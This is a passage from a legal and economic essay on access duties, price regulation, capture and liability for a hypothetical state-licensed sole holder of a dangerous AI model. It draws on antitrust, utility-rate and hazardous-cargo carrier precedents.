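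He proposes relaxing the indispensability requirement, which he concedes may be too strict for digital markets, and examining the reason for the refusal more closely. A refusal would be abusive only if objective evidence showed that excluding competition was its sole explanation. Besanson and Celani prefer a much lower threshold, asking whether the conduct materially raises competitors' costs or weakens their ability to compete.

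Zapata Sevilla's concern about investment is reasonable while several companies are racing to build models, because a rule that made every successful model common property would discourage them from investing. The concern is weaker once the state has banned the race, since nobody is competing to build the next model and the holder already has protection that no ordinary innovator has. A holder of dangerous AI would also almost always pass his test. Danger is nearly always a plausible explanation for refusing someone access, so exclusion would hardly ever be the only one.

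The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes standing duties on "gatekeepers", the large companies that control important digital platforms. Many respondents to a consultation wanted the Act to cover AI comprehensively. The European Commission replied in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) that the Act did not need amending. By then it had designated seven companies and 23 services, such as Google Search and WhatsApp. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven, and the Act has no separate category for generative AI.

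The Commission left open some regulation of AI under the Act, but nothing it is doing gives an outsider a right to use a dangerous model. It is monitoring AI tools inside the designated services and considering whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, which the Act covers. Its current cases mostly concern AI companies that want access to another company's platform. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Android should work with AI services, and it has a separate competition case about Meta's policy of keeping AI providers off WhatsApp.

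### The *MCI* test applied to a sole holder

Suppose Congress allows only one company to possess a model that can break into most software, and says nothing about access. The company sells security tests to banks. A smaller firm that sells the same kind of test asks for hosted access to the model, and the company refuses.

The firm must first prove that a monopolist controls an essential facility. The claim fails if skilled people with weaker models still find enough flaws to win customers, even if the monopolist's model is the best in the world. The firm would need evidence such as banks refusing to hire any tester who lacked the model. The holder must also be a body that antitrust law covers. In *US Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that the Postal Service was part of the government and outside the antitrust laws, so a federal agency that held the model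 would probably be exempt too.

The ban establishes that the firm could not duplicate the model. *MCI* directly supports this, because the court noted that regulators would not have authorised a second local telephone network, apart from its cost. European law also counts legal obstacles to duplication. Without a ban, this element would be hard to prove, because if published models trail the leader by three or four months, a judge could reasonably tell the firm to wait for a comparable one.

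An outright refusal to serve a competing tester clearly satisfies the third element, denial of use. Poor service is harder to prove. Besanson and Celani suggest repeatedly measuring the service that similar customers receive. They would flag a gap of more than, for example, 15% in the slowest response times or in refusal rates over a rolling seven-day period, unless the provider has documented an objective reason for it. These measurements would give a court stronger evidence than the tester's suspicions.

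The remaining element is feasibility, the only one that addresses safety. Connecting another customer to a hosted model is technically easy. But feasibility also covers any legitimate business reason for refusing, so the holder can argue that the firm's staff might misuse the model or let a thief into the account. In America the firm has to prove this element too, so it would need to show that the holder could serve it safely, even though the holder has most of the evidence. In Europe the holder would have to justify the refusal.

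The best evidence of why the holder refused access would be how it treats others. If it already serves fifty testing firms under live monitoring, and the applicant's security is as good as theirs, the refusal looks commercial. If it serves none, the judge would have to rely on expert testimony to assess the danger.

Even a careful judge could get the total risk wrong by deciding one application at a time. Suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a serious leak or misuse. With fifty customers, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 40%, even though admitting each one seems reasonable on its own. A regulator could cap the number of customers or tighten the conditions for all of them, but a court hearing one firm's complaint has no good way to do either.

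### Who has no claim, and who would set the terms

Because the doctrine protects competition, a university or hospital that only wants to use the model usually has no claim, and a foreign state usually has none either. In *Pfizer v. India* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed India to sue American drug companies for antitrust damages, but India alleged that they had conspired to overcharge it. A ministry that is refused the model for national defence has no comparable complaint, and American antitrust law excludes most harm to competition in foreign markets. A state-owned company that sold security tests in the United States would have a better argument, much as the towns in *Otter Tail* did.

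European law gives customers somewhat more protection, because Article 102 also forbids a dominant company to exploit them through excessive prices or unfair terms. A European hospital that already had access could therefore challenge what it paid. American law has no equivalent and lets a lawful monopolist charge a monopoly price. Neither rule gives the hospital a general right to become a customer.

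If a competitor won its case, the court would still have to set the price, the quality of service and the monitoring, and might have to do so again whenever the holder released a new model. Wong-Ervin and colleagues cite the economist Dennis Carlton's objections that courts would become regulators without a regulator's expertise, and that two firms would cooperate voluntarily if it were efficient. The first objection is convincing, but the second is weaker here because a holder might protect its own testing business by refusing a deal that would benefit everyone else.

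In *Terminal Railroad* the Supreme Court avoided setting terms by leaving the companies to bargain under threat of a break-up. A sole holder would have little reason to fear a break-up, since it would spread the dangerous capability to more companies. Fines would be a more credible threat, but they come late. Enel X first approached Google in September 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. AliveCor lost the old heart-rate data in 2018, sued in 2021 and lost its appeal in 2026. After a delay that long, a legally protected holder would still be the only supplier, but a small testing firm would probably have closed.

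## What economics predicts about a regulated sole holder

Since courts are poorly placed to set prices, a law that created a sole holder would probably leave that job to a regulator. Economists have studied regulated monopolies since the age of the railways. They have explained how a regulator can calculate a reasonable price, and how a company can charge that price and still exclude its competitors.

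### Monopoly by cost and monopoly by law

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $5 to run for each unit of use. One company serving a billion units spends $15 billion. Two companies that each train a model and split the customers spend $25 billion in total. Economists call such costs subadditive, meaning that if C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), however the firms divide the output.

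A large initial cost does not guarantee a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory. Once the factory is running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. Airlines and power stations looked like natural monopolies but turned out not to be.

A monopoly imposed for safety has a different justification. The government forbids rival models because each additional holder creates another chance of theft or misuse, and it may do so even where competition would make AI cheaper. The ban leaves the regulator with less information about the holder's costs. When trucks began to take freight from American railways, everyone could see that the railways' cost advantage had shrunk. But if nobody may try to build a cheaper model, the regulator could go years without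 learning that the holder's costs are too high.

### Do frontier models tend towards monopoly?

The argument that machine learning tends toward natural monopoly is older than ChatGPT. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, reasoned that training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost per query falls as use grows. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied similar reasoning to the models behind chatbots. OpenAI had reportedly spent over $100 million training GPT-4, but it could spread that cost over many industries because the same model could plan a holiday or check computer code. Data, chips and skilled engineers were also scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected one company or a handful to control the most advanced models, with intense competition among less advanced ones. They noted that a single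 producer would in principle be efficient, because several companies training large models for the same tasks duplicate one another's spending.

Competitors caught up faster than this argument suggested. Abbott and Marar report in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that seventeen laboratories had models better than GPT-4 by November 2024. Goldstein and Salib offer two explanations. First, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Second, ability rises slowly with computing power, so a company that accepts being slightly behind the leader can spend far less. The final training of DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed GPT-4, cost just over $5 million, excluding the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib add that training costs are small relative to the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train,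 in a year when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue.

The gap between the leaders and the open-weight models has not widened steadily since then, though it should have if rising costs were shutting followers out. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights were released in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon Ergo 175. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

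Leading companies have some power over prices. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only three points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Customers also stick with familiar products. Abbott and Marar put ChatGPT's share of chatbot use at 61% in December 2025, long after other models had caught up with GPT-4. But this looks like ordinary, imperfect competition. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, compares this market with American mobile telephony, where three large networks and several smaller ones survive despite the cost of building each one.

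A stricter test leads to much the same conclusion. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish (2026) would regulate something as a natural monopoly only if it meets five conditions. It must have economies of scale or network effects that never run out, differ little from its substitutes, be separable from the competitive parts of the business, have been a monopoly for long enough, and serve a social purpose that justifies the risks of regulation. The test applies to a particular asset or service, never to a whole company. Frontier models fail the duration condition because the lead keeps passing from one developer to another.

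The law would therefore create the monopoly, and customers would lose the benefits of competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. They also observe that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. If the state banned followers from acquiring a dangerous capability, that limit would disappear for the very service the excluded parties want, and the regulator would have to hold down prices instead.

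### How a regulator works out the price

The basic American standard for regulated prices comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944). Hope sold gas from West Virginia to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The cities of Cleveland and Akron complained about its prices, and the Commission ordered a cut worth at least $3.6 million a year. The Court upheld the order and declined to prescribe a formula, since "it is the result reached not the method employed which is controlling". A reasonable price must balance the interests of consumers and investors. Investors should earn about what they would from other businesses with similar risks, and the return should be enough to keep the company's credit sound and let it raise money.

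Regulators usually apply this standard with an equation:

revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the money invested in the business that customers have not yet repaid. Depreciation is the part they repay each year. In *Hope*, the Commission started from about $52 million of property at cost, subtracted $22 million for wear and used-up gas, and added about $4 million, mostly working capital. The resulting base was $33.7 million, and a 6.5% return on it came to $2.2 million a year.

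If a sole holder has a rate base of $40 billion, an allowed return of 10%, operating costs of $12 billion a year and sales of 1.2 billion units, its first-year price depends heavily on how long the regulator expects the investment to last.

| | Five-year life | Two-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $12bn | $12bn |
| Depreciation | $8bn | $20bn |
| Return on the base | $4bn | $4bn |
| Revenue required | $24bn | $36bn |
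| Price per unit | $20 | $30 |

A gas company cannot easily manipulate this estimate. Hope's geologists and the Commission's differed by about 1% on how much gas remained. A model's useful life depends on when something better appears, and a sole holder would decide when that happens. It could claim a two-year life, collect the whole $40 billion in that time and keep selling the old model. The regulator should then cut the price to $10 from the third year, since only the operating costs remain. If the regulator instead assumed five years and the model became useless after two, the holder would fail to recover $24 billion. The Court said that regulation does not guarantee a company net revenues, but investors who feared such a loss would demand a higher return from the start.

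The main dispute in *Hope* was how to value the company's investment. Construction costs had risen, so Hope wanted a $66 million base that reflected the cost of replacing its property. The Commission used the original cost. If the cost of training a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that cost $40 billion would cost only $5 billion to reproduce after two years. Unlike Hope, a sole holder would therefore probably insist on original cost, and it could fairly argue that it had spent the money. It would have a weaker argument for adding old research salaries to the base. Hope similarly tried to add about $17 million of spending, mostly on drilling wells, that it had already booked as operating expenses. The Commission refused because customers would have paid for the same wells twice.

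Regulated prices would also lag behind a fast-moving industry. Cleveland and Akron complained in July 1938, but the Commission did not issue its order until May 1942. It found that Hope had overcharged one distributor by $3.2 million in 1940 alone, but it could not award refunds. An AI regulator would need the power to award refunds and to set a provisional price within weeks.

The *Hope* standard also leaves out people who are neither investors nor customers. West Virginia argued that the lower price would reduce its tax revenue and discourage companies from exploring for new gas. The Court replied that Congress had not told the Commission to weigh such harms when setting prices. Cheap access to a dangerous model could also harm outsiders, because more people would use it. The regulator could consider that risk in the admission test, but could consider it in setting the price only if legislators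 told it to.

A stricter admission test would raise the price for the remaining customers. If the regulator turned away customers who account for a quarter of use, and operating costs fell only to $10 billion, the price under the five-year assumption would rise from $20 to about $24.40.

### Who pays to check the customers

Suppose that checking a user's identity, purpose and security costs $50,000, on top of the $20 price per unit. If each applicant pays for its own check, a university that needs 1,000 units pays $70 per unit, and a large firm that needs a million units pays $20.05 per unit.

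Both customers have paid the cost they caused, so the holder can say it treated them equally. The university can reply that it pays three and a half times as much per unit as the firm for the same service. If there are 2,000 users, their checks cost $100 million. Spreading that over 1.2 billion units would add about eight cents to the unit price and cut the university's bill from $70,000 to about $20,080. The firm would then pay about $83,000 towards vetting, $33,000 more than its own check cost, and could complain that it is subsidising other users.

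A ban on undue discrimination does not settle whether to spread the cost of the check or charge each applicant individually, because each method treats customers equally by one measure and unequally by another. Spreading the cost makes more sense for a sole holder. The check mainly protects the public, who benefit just as much when the user is small. The access duty is also meant to make exclusion tolerable, and a price of $70 would not do that for most universities. Charging individually would also burden foreign applicants the most, because their records are harder to verify.

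If checks were free, people with little use for the model would apply, and each check would cost other users $50,000. A modest application fee, credited against later use, would discourage them. It would be better still for an independent body to check each user once and issue a certificate that stays valid when the holder replaces its model. The holder then could not inflate the cost of vetting a competitor.

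### What a competitor should pay

Setting the access price is harder when the holder also sells finished products. Suppose each finished security test uses one unit of model access. The holder sells the test for $30, of which $8 covers downstream work, such as interpreting the results and writing the report. A smaller testing firm wants to buy the unit and do the downstream work itself.

The economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed the efficient component pricing rule for this situation. Under the rule, the competitor pays the holder's retail price minus the downstream cost the holder avoids, here $30 − $8 = $22. A firm that can do the downstream work for $7 would make a dollar, while one that needs $9 would lose money and should stay out. The work therefore goes to whoever can do it at the lowest cost.

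The rule also protects whatever profit the holder was already making. If a unit costs $20, including a fair return, the holder makes an extra $2 whether it sells a test for $30 or access for $22. Competition can lower the cost of writing reports, but it can't remove the monopoly profit, because the access price includes it. If the retail price were $50, the same rule would set access at $42.

This objection has persuaded some regulators. In 1996 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to use the rule for access to local telephone networks, because existing retail prices did not reflect costs. The rule works better when a regulator has already reviewed the retail price. If the regulator cut the price of the finished test to $28, the rule would give an access price of $20, the same price the cost calculation gives. Without such a review, a sole holder could offer everyone access on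 identical terms and still collect its full monopoly profit.

### Overinvestment

A company that earns a return on its rate base has a reason to enlarge it. *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) made this problem famous. If the holder can raise money at 8% and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $1 billion of investment brings its owners another $20 million a year. If the investment has a five-year life, customers pay $300 million for it in the first year, which adds 25 cents to the price of each unit. Salaries are operating costs and earn no return, so the holder would rather buy more chips than pay engineers to make the model run on fewer. It also has a reason to expand into neighbouring markets if the regulator will let it add that investment to the base.

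Cutting the allowed return to exactly 8% removes the company's gain from overbuilding, but the company still gains nothing from economising because customers reimburse it for whatever it spends.

The effect appears in American electricity and gas. In *Rate of return regulation revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) found, in a large database of price reviews, that regulators allowed shareholders returns considerably above several benchmarks for the cost of capital. A return on equity one percentage point higher was associated with 2–4% more capital. Companies also timed their requests for new reviews, so allowed returns rose with the cost of capital faster than they fell with it. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate the excess cost to consumers at $7 billion a year. On a capital base of $40 billion, a similar response to one extra percentage point would mean $0.8–1.6 billion of additional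 investment.

Some overinvestment by a sole holder might be welcome, since better-funded defences are part of the case for having only one holder. But the incentive favours expensive assets over more useful spending. The holder earns a return on a fortified data centre but not on a larger team watching for stolen accounts. A regulator would also find it hard to reject spending that the holder described as necessary for security.

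A regulator could instead cap the price for several years and let the holder keep whatever it saves. British regulators adopted such caps for telephones in the 1980s. A cap rewards a company for cutting waste, but also for cutting anything whose loss customers are slow to notice. For a dangerous model, that would include monitoring and the vetting of other users. The regulator would need to reimburse those costs separately and inspect the work.

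### Capture

Regulators sometimes serve the companies they supervise, a problem known as capture. Vipra and Korinek list it among the risks of a concentrated AI market. In an early study of utility regulation, *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulatory commissions between 1912 and 1937. After allowing for differences such as fuel costs and urban population, they found no clear sign that commissions had lowered prices.

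Later work weakened that conclusion. The economist Sam Peltzman reported a mistake in the original calculations, and the corrected estimates are compatible with a substantial reduction in prices. Critics also pointed out that many cities controlled electricity companies through their franchises before the states created commissions, so the comparison was partly between two kinds of regulation. In 1978, however, Gregg Jarrell found that the states that adopted commissions early had started with relatively low prices and profits, and that both rose afterwards, as one would expect if the companies had wanted regulation to protect them from competition. Together, these studies show that creating a commission does not guarantee lower prices, though they do not show that price review is useless.

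A regulator of dangerous AI would be unusually easy to capture. It would depend on the holder for most of its knowledge of what the model can do. If building such models were illegal elsewhere, the holder would also be one of the few other places its technical staff could work in the field. The regulator's government might be the holder's largest customer, and would not want a dispute over a foreign university's access to delay a new model for its intelligence agencies.

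Existing customers could also capture the regulator. Fifty approved testing firms would have good reason to support a demanding admission test, because it would keep out new competitors. They could sincerely argue that new entrants were a security risk while profiting from their exclusion.

*Hope* suggests a partial remedy. East Ohio Gas, the distributor in that case, had little reason to object when its sister company overcharged it, because Standard Oil owned both. Cleveland and Akron complained because their residents paid the bills. An AI statute could likewise give rejected applicants and foreign governments the right to challenge decisions, and pay for an advocate with the security clearance to examine the holder's evidence.

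### Safety screening and degraded service

The lower the regulator sets the access price, the stronger the holder's motive to treat competitors badly. In the earlier example, an access price of $22 gives the holder its extra $2 whoever sells the test. If the regulator cuts the access price to $20, the holder loses that $2 whenever a competitor wins the customer. A competitor with downstream costs of $7 can now supply a test for $27 and undercut the holder's $30. But if the holder's extra checks and slow responses add $4 to the competitor's staff costs, the competitor's total rises to $31 and the customer goes back to the holder, even though the regulator's records still show everyone paying the same $20 for access.

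The Bell System, AT&T's old telephone monopoly, shows how a safety argument can serve this purpose. According to Lawrence, Bell controlled 85% of local telephone service and 82% of the equipment market before its break-up, and it forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines. Bell said the ban protected the network from harm. The Federal Communications Commission struck down the ban in its 1968 *Carterfone* decision. Bell then required many outside devices to connect through a protective unit that it supplied and charged for. The Commission eventually replaced this arrangement with published technical standards and let customers plug in any device that met them. Lawrence credits the opening of the network with nearly doubling the number of equipment firms between 1967 and 1972, and with new products such as the answering machine and the computer modem.

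Bell's concern had some basis, since a badly made device can damage a telephone line, but an engineer could settle the matter by testing the device. Nobody can test a customer's intentions that way, and the holder of a dangerous model has many more ways to interfere. The holder can ask for another identity document, hold a request for human review, limit the number of files a customer may submit, or set its filters to refuse anything that resembles an attack. Each is a sensible precaution in some circumstances. A security tester's work resembles an attack by its nature, so a cautious filter would hamper competing testers even if the holder never named them.

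The holder could also say that explaining a refusal would teach criminals how to avoid the next one. That is often true, but without an explanation the customer can't check whether the holder is being honest. The regulator has its own reasons to accept the holder's claim. The public will blame the regulator if it orders the holder to relax a filter and someone then attacks a hospital, but hardly anyone will notice if it leaves the filter alone and a small testing firm closes.

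Comparing response times and refusal rates would expose crude discrimination, but the holder could answer that riskier customers deserve closer attention. A stronger rule would require the holder's own testing business to use the same queue, filters and approval process as its competitors. In 2005, British Telecom accepted a similar obligation to supply certain network products to competitors through the same systems and on the same timescales as to its own retail business. Under such a rule, an unnecessary filter would also hinder the holder's testers, who would complain to colleagues with the power to change it. The rule would be less effective if those testers had private access to the engineers, who could tell them how to word a request.

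Separating the businesses removes the commercial motive. McNish suggests placing a natural monopoly asset in its own regulated utility and leaving the products built on it to competition. Bell's break-up suggests this can work. Lawrence reports that the local telephone companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm in 1982, when both belonged to the same group, and 58% in 1986, after they had been separated. A sole holder barred from selling security tests would have no reason to favour one testing firm over another, though its engineers would learn less about how the model performs in practice. It would still have a reason to refuse too many customers, because one disastrous approval could end its monopoly, while a refusal loses it only one sale.

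## Cases where a supplier of dangerous goods had to serve

Like a sole holder of dangerous AI, a railway that carries chlorine has good reason to turn customers away, because one accident could ruin it. American railways have tried for decades to avoid such cargo, but regulators and courts have repeatedly made them carry it, so the old exception for dangerous goods has almost disappeared for railways. By contrast, American scientists who wanted to study cannabis had only one lawful domestic source from 1968, a university, and some could not get what they needed. Both cases are domestic, whereas in uranium enrichment whole states depended on a foreign supplier.

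### Nuclear waste and special trains

In the 1960s and 1970s, railways in the eastern United States left nuclear materials out of their published price lists. They carried spent reactor fuel and contaminated waste, but only under private contracts. These typically let the railway end the service at any time, limited its liability and required short, slow trains on chosen routes. A federal energy agency and several electricity companies complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which ordered the railways to publish reasonable rates.

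Twenty-two railways challenged the order in *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (Peck, 1979). They argued that they were not common carriers of nuclear material because they had never offered to carry it for the public. They also argued that an accident with this cargo could do unique harm. They cited their own "lamentably poor" safety records to show that they were unfit for regular shipments.

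The federal appeals court upheld the order. Judge Peck reasoned that the Interstate Commerce Act imposed duties on railways that did not depend on "holding out". The railways had carried this material for years, and nuclear reactors were expected to produce perhaps a quarter of the country's electricity by 1985. The Commission had also found that moving the waste by truck would take more journeys, cause more accidents and expose more people to radiation.

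This reasoning would help applicants to an AI holder that already serves a few chosen customers under private contracts, but would help less against a laboratory that serves nobody. Peck accepted that a railway need not carry everything, citing silverware that one railway had never carried and other carriers were better suited to handle.

Peck also explained that Congress had left it to the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide whether a cargo is too dangerous. If a shipment met their rules, a railway could not argue to the Interstate Commerce Commission that nobody should carry it. The railway had to take that argument to the safety agencies, and Peck noted that none of the twenty-two had commented on those agencies' rules. A railway could still ask the Interstate Commerce Commission to approve a stricter practice if it could show that the practice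 was just and reasonable.

The railways then published rates that required special trains, which carried no other freight and travelled at no more than 35 miles per hour. When a special train met another train, one had to stand still while the other passed. The Commission found that this service cost several times as much as an ordinary train without a matching gain in safety, and it cancelled the rates.

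A second appeals court agreed in *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (Wald, 1981). Judge Wald wrote that a safety measure is reasonable only if its benefit is in proportion to its cost and it is an economical way to get that benefit. Where expert agencies have written comprehensive rules, a court should presume that costly extra measures are unnecessary. The agencies already required armed escorts, approved routes and heavily shielded casks weighing about 300,000 pounds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also considered special trains and rejected them.

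Wald left the railways several ways to overcome the presumption, but they used none of them. They could have shown that the agencies had not meant their rules to be complete, had not known about the extra measure, or had given the railways no real chance to propose it. They could also have pointed to unusual conditions on their own lines.

The evidence on special trains was less clear than the court's decision suggests. An official study had used two models to estimate deaths from accidents. In one, ordinary trains would cause one fatal cancer every 1,660 years and special trains one every 6,250 years. In the other, ordinary trains would cause one every six months and special trains one every five years. The study concluded that the difference in environmental impact was very small under both models, partly because special trains slightly increased the risks of accident-free journeys, and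 the court accepted this. But the choice of model changed the estimate for ordinary trains more than 3,000-fold, while the choice of train changed it at most tenfold. Estimates of the harm from a dangerous AI capability could easily differ as much, and Wald's test would then give great power to whoever chose the model.

### Chlorine and 800 feet of track

Union Pacific had a better safety argument in 2009. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2009), a customer had asked it for rates to move chlorine, a gas that can kill if inhaled, from Utah to four places in Texas and Louisiana. The trips would average 1,900 miles and pass through several large cities, including areas the government considered likely terrorist targets. Union Pacific replied that all four destinations were within 300 miles of another ample supply, so the long trips would endanger people needlessly. It declined to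 quote rates until the Surface Transportation Board, the successor to the Interstate Commerce Commission, had ruled.

The safety agencies sided with the customer. Watson reports in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that the Transportation Security Administration denied that an exemption would make the railways safer. The Department of Transportation said that only Congress could change a carrier's duty. CSX was the only other railway to support Union Pacific. Shipping groups disputed Union Pacific's account, pointing out that the customer had sent chlorine out of Utah by rail for thirty years.

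The Board ruled in June 2009 that Union Pacific had to quote rates for carrying chlorine. It reasoned that an exemption would override the judgment of the agencies that had written the safety rules. The ruling was about who may decide that a risk is too great, so the Board did not have to make the implausible finding that a 1,900-mile journey was as safe as a 300-mile one. A railway that fears lawsuits has its own reasons for wanting to be rid of chlorine, and outsiders cannot easily tell those reasons from concern for the public. The drawback of this rule is that a carrier must sometimes run a risk that it has correctly identified as avoidable.

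A carrier that must quote a price could still quote one that nobody would pay to avoid the shipment. The Surface Transportation Board (2010) prevented this when it found Union Pacific's rates for two other chlorine shipments, from Utah to Arizona, unreasonably high. The customer could recover up to $1 million over five years. An appeals court let the decision stand (FindLaw, *Union Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd., No. 10-1019*, 2010).

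The broadest statement of the rule came from a dispute over about 800 feet of railway track in New Jersey. James Riffin and a partner wanted to operate the track without any duty to carry toxic gases. They said the insurance would cost too much and that the track's owner feared being sued. Riffin also argued that carriers at common law could choose which goods to accept. The Surface Transportation Board rejected their application, and an appeals court upheld that decision in *James Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board and United States of America* (Rogers, 2013).

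Judge Rogers explained that when comprehensive safety rules cover a cargo, a request to ship it is presumptively reasonable, whether the railway is new or old. The national network would have gaps if every new railway could choose its own exceptions. A railway also could not refuse because it did not think the duty was "worth it". It could avoid the duty only by giving up the line, ending service on it, or declaring an embargo, which is a temporary suspension.

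The concern about gaps is stronger for a sole holder. If one railway refuses chlorine, a customer may find another route, but if the sole holder refuses to serve a use, no one else can lawfully serve it. The legal basis of *Riffin* is weaker than its logic, however. The judges upheld the Board's reading of an unclear statute because *Chevron* required them to defer to any permissible reading by an agency, and the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. This is another reason for a legislature to spell out an AI holder's duties.

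### Separating the rule-maker from the supplier

Under these decisions, safety agencies set the conditions for moving a dangerous cargo, the railway carries any cargo that meets them, and the Board hears complaints and reviews prices. A railway that wants stricter conditions has to persuade a safety agency or the Board.

The arrangement works only because safety agencies regulate the shipments heavily. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Transportation of Hazardous Materials* (2009) describes rules that limit trains carrying toxic gases to 50 miles per hour and require sturdier tank cars. Railways must also compare possible routes on at least 27 risk factors. In areas at high risk of attack, they may not leave a car unattended in an unsecured place before the receiver takes charge of it. The railway industry estimates that the new tank-car standards would cut the chance of a leak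 in an accident by more than 70%.

For a sole holder, an agency would write the admission test and the holder would apply it. If the holder imposed an extra filter on a competing security tester, it would have to prove that the agency's conditions were inadequate for that customer. Under *Conrail*, it would also have to show that the filter's benefit justified the burden on the customer. Usually it is the tester who has to prove that a filter is unnecessary, without knowing how it works.

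The Department found that trucking companies, airlines and shipping lines mostly had no duty to carry hazardous cargo, and that their customers were generally content. More than 25,000 trucking firms had registered to carry it, so a customer refused by one could call another. Even so, some shipping lines had become reluctant to accept explosives and radioactive material. Customers who can choose among thousands of suppliers often don't need a duty to serve, but a sole holder's customers would have no other supplier.

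### Who pays for an accident

The safety rules did not relieve railways of liability for accidents. In January 2005 a Norfolk Southern train hit a parked train in Graniteville, South Carolina, because railway employees had left a switch in the wrong position. Chlorine escaped, nine people died and 554 others were injured. The accident cost an estimated $138 million, excluding the chlorine clean-up.

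The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Rail Liability Study* (2017) explains that American law generally makes whoever was negligent pay, with no upper limit. More than one company can be at fault. After a tank car leaked and burned in New Orleans in 1987, nine defendants, including the railway, the shipper and the car's owner, shared the compensation.

A railway cannot fully insure itself against the worst case. In 2009 the Department found that the largest railways could buy about $1 billion of insurance, but the railways estimated that a catastrophic gas leak in a crowded place would cost $5–6 billion. Insurers would not offer more because there had been too few such accidents to estimate the risk.

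Railways could pass on the cost of the insurance they bought. Each of the seven largest spent $18–25 million a year on it, and toxic gases accounted for more than half of that cost despite being only 0.3% of rail freight. Half of the seven railways' total, spread over the roughly 100,000 carloads of toxic gas moved each year, comes to $630–875 a carload. The Department found no evidence that railways had to carry such goods at a loss. But the insurance covers only the first billion dollars of damage. Beyond that, the railway pays until it is bankrupt, and then victims or taxpayers bear the rest of the loss.

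In 2013, a parked oil train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. The railway had $25 million of insurance and faced at least $200 million in liability. It declared bankruptcy, and the government of Quebec bore much of the cost of cleaning up and rebuilding. Other companies involved in the shipment contributed to a compensation fund in exchange for immunity from lawsuits.

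Railways have tried to make customers share the liability. In 2011 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board to settle a dispute over the indemnity terms the railway imposed on shippers (*Union Pacific Railroad Company—Petition for Declaratory Order*, 2011). The American Chemistry Council complains in *Railroad Liability and Insurance Requirements for Shipments of Hazardous Materials* (2023) that railways use their market power to make customers bear risks that the railways are best able to reduce. But the Association of American Railroads argues in *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?* that customers might switch to safer substances if prices reflected the full risk.

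Both arguments would arise again with a sole holder. The holder could reasonably pay for a theft from its own computers, and a customer for misuse by its own staff, since each is best placed to prevent that kind of harm. If the holder had to serve a customer and then pay for whatever the customer did, it would look for excuses to refuse. But if it never had to pay, it would have less reason to watch for misuse. Neither the holder nor a typical customer could pay for a catastrophe.

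The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses this last problem for American nuclear power. As the Department described it in 2009, each reactor operator buys as much private insurance as it can. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every nuclear power producer pays up to $95.8 million into a common pool, and the federal government covers the rest. Resources' *New Perspectives on Transporting Nuclear Wastes in Dedicated Trains* reports that railways wanted similar protection, and that the federal indemnity was up to $500 million. It was unclear whether the scheme would compensate for closing a railway line after an accident in which nothing leaked. A sole holder of dangerous AI would have no fellow producers to share the expense, so the money would have to come from its customers or from taxpayers.

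### One farm for research cannabis

The Controlled Substances Act, the main American law on restricted drugs, requires the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to keep the most tightly controlled drugs out of illegal hands by limiting how many establishments may make them in bulk. But those establishments must be able to give medicine and science an adequate, uninterrupted supply under adequately competitive conditions. A sole holder of dangerous AI raises the same trade-off between security and supply.

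The DEA settled on one producer for cannabis. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a research centre at the University of Mississippi had held the necessary registration and a government contract since 1968. The National Institute on Drug Abuse managed the contract and opened it to bids every five years, so another grower could compete to replace the university but not to sell alongside it. Reason's *Uncle Sam's Pot Farm Maintains Its Monopoly* notes that having a single producer was unusual, because licensed laboratories could make other drugs in the same legal category for research.

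Lyle Craker, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied in June 2001 to become a second grower. His sponsor was MAPS, an organisation that wanted to develop marijuana into a prescription medicine. In 2007 a DEA administrative law judge recommended that the agency approve the application. According to Courthouse News, the judge found the existing supply inadequate because NIDA had refused to provide cannabis to some researchers.

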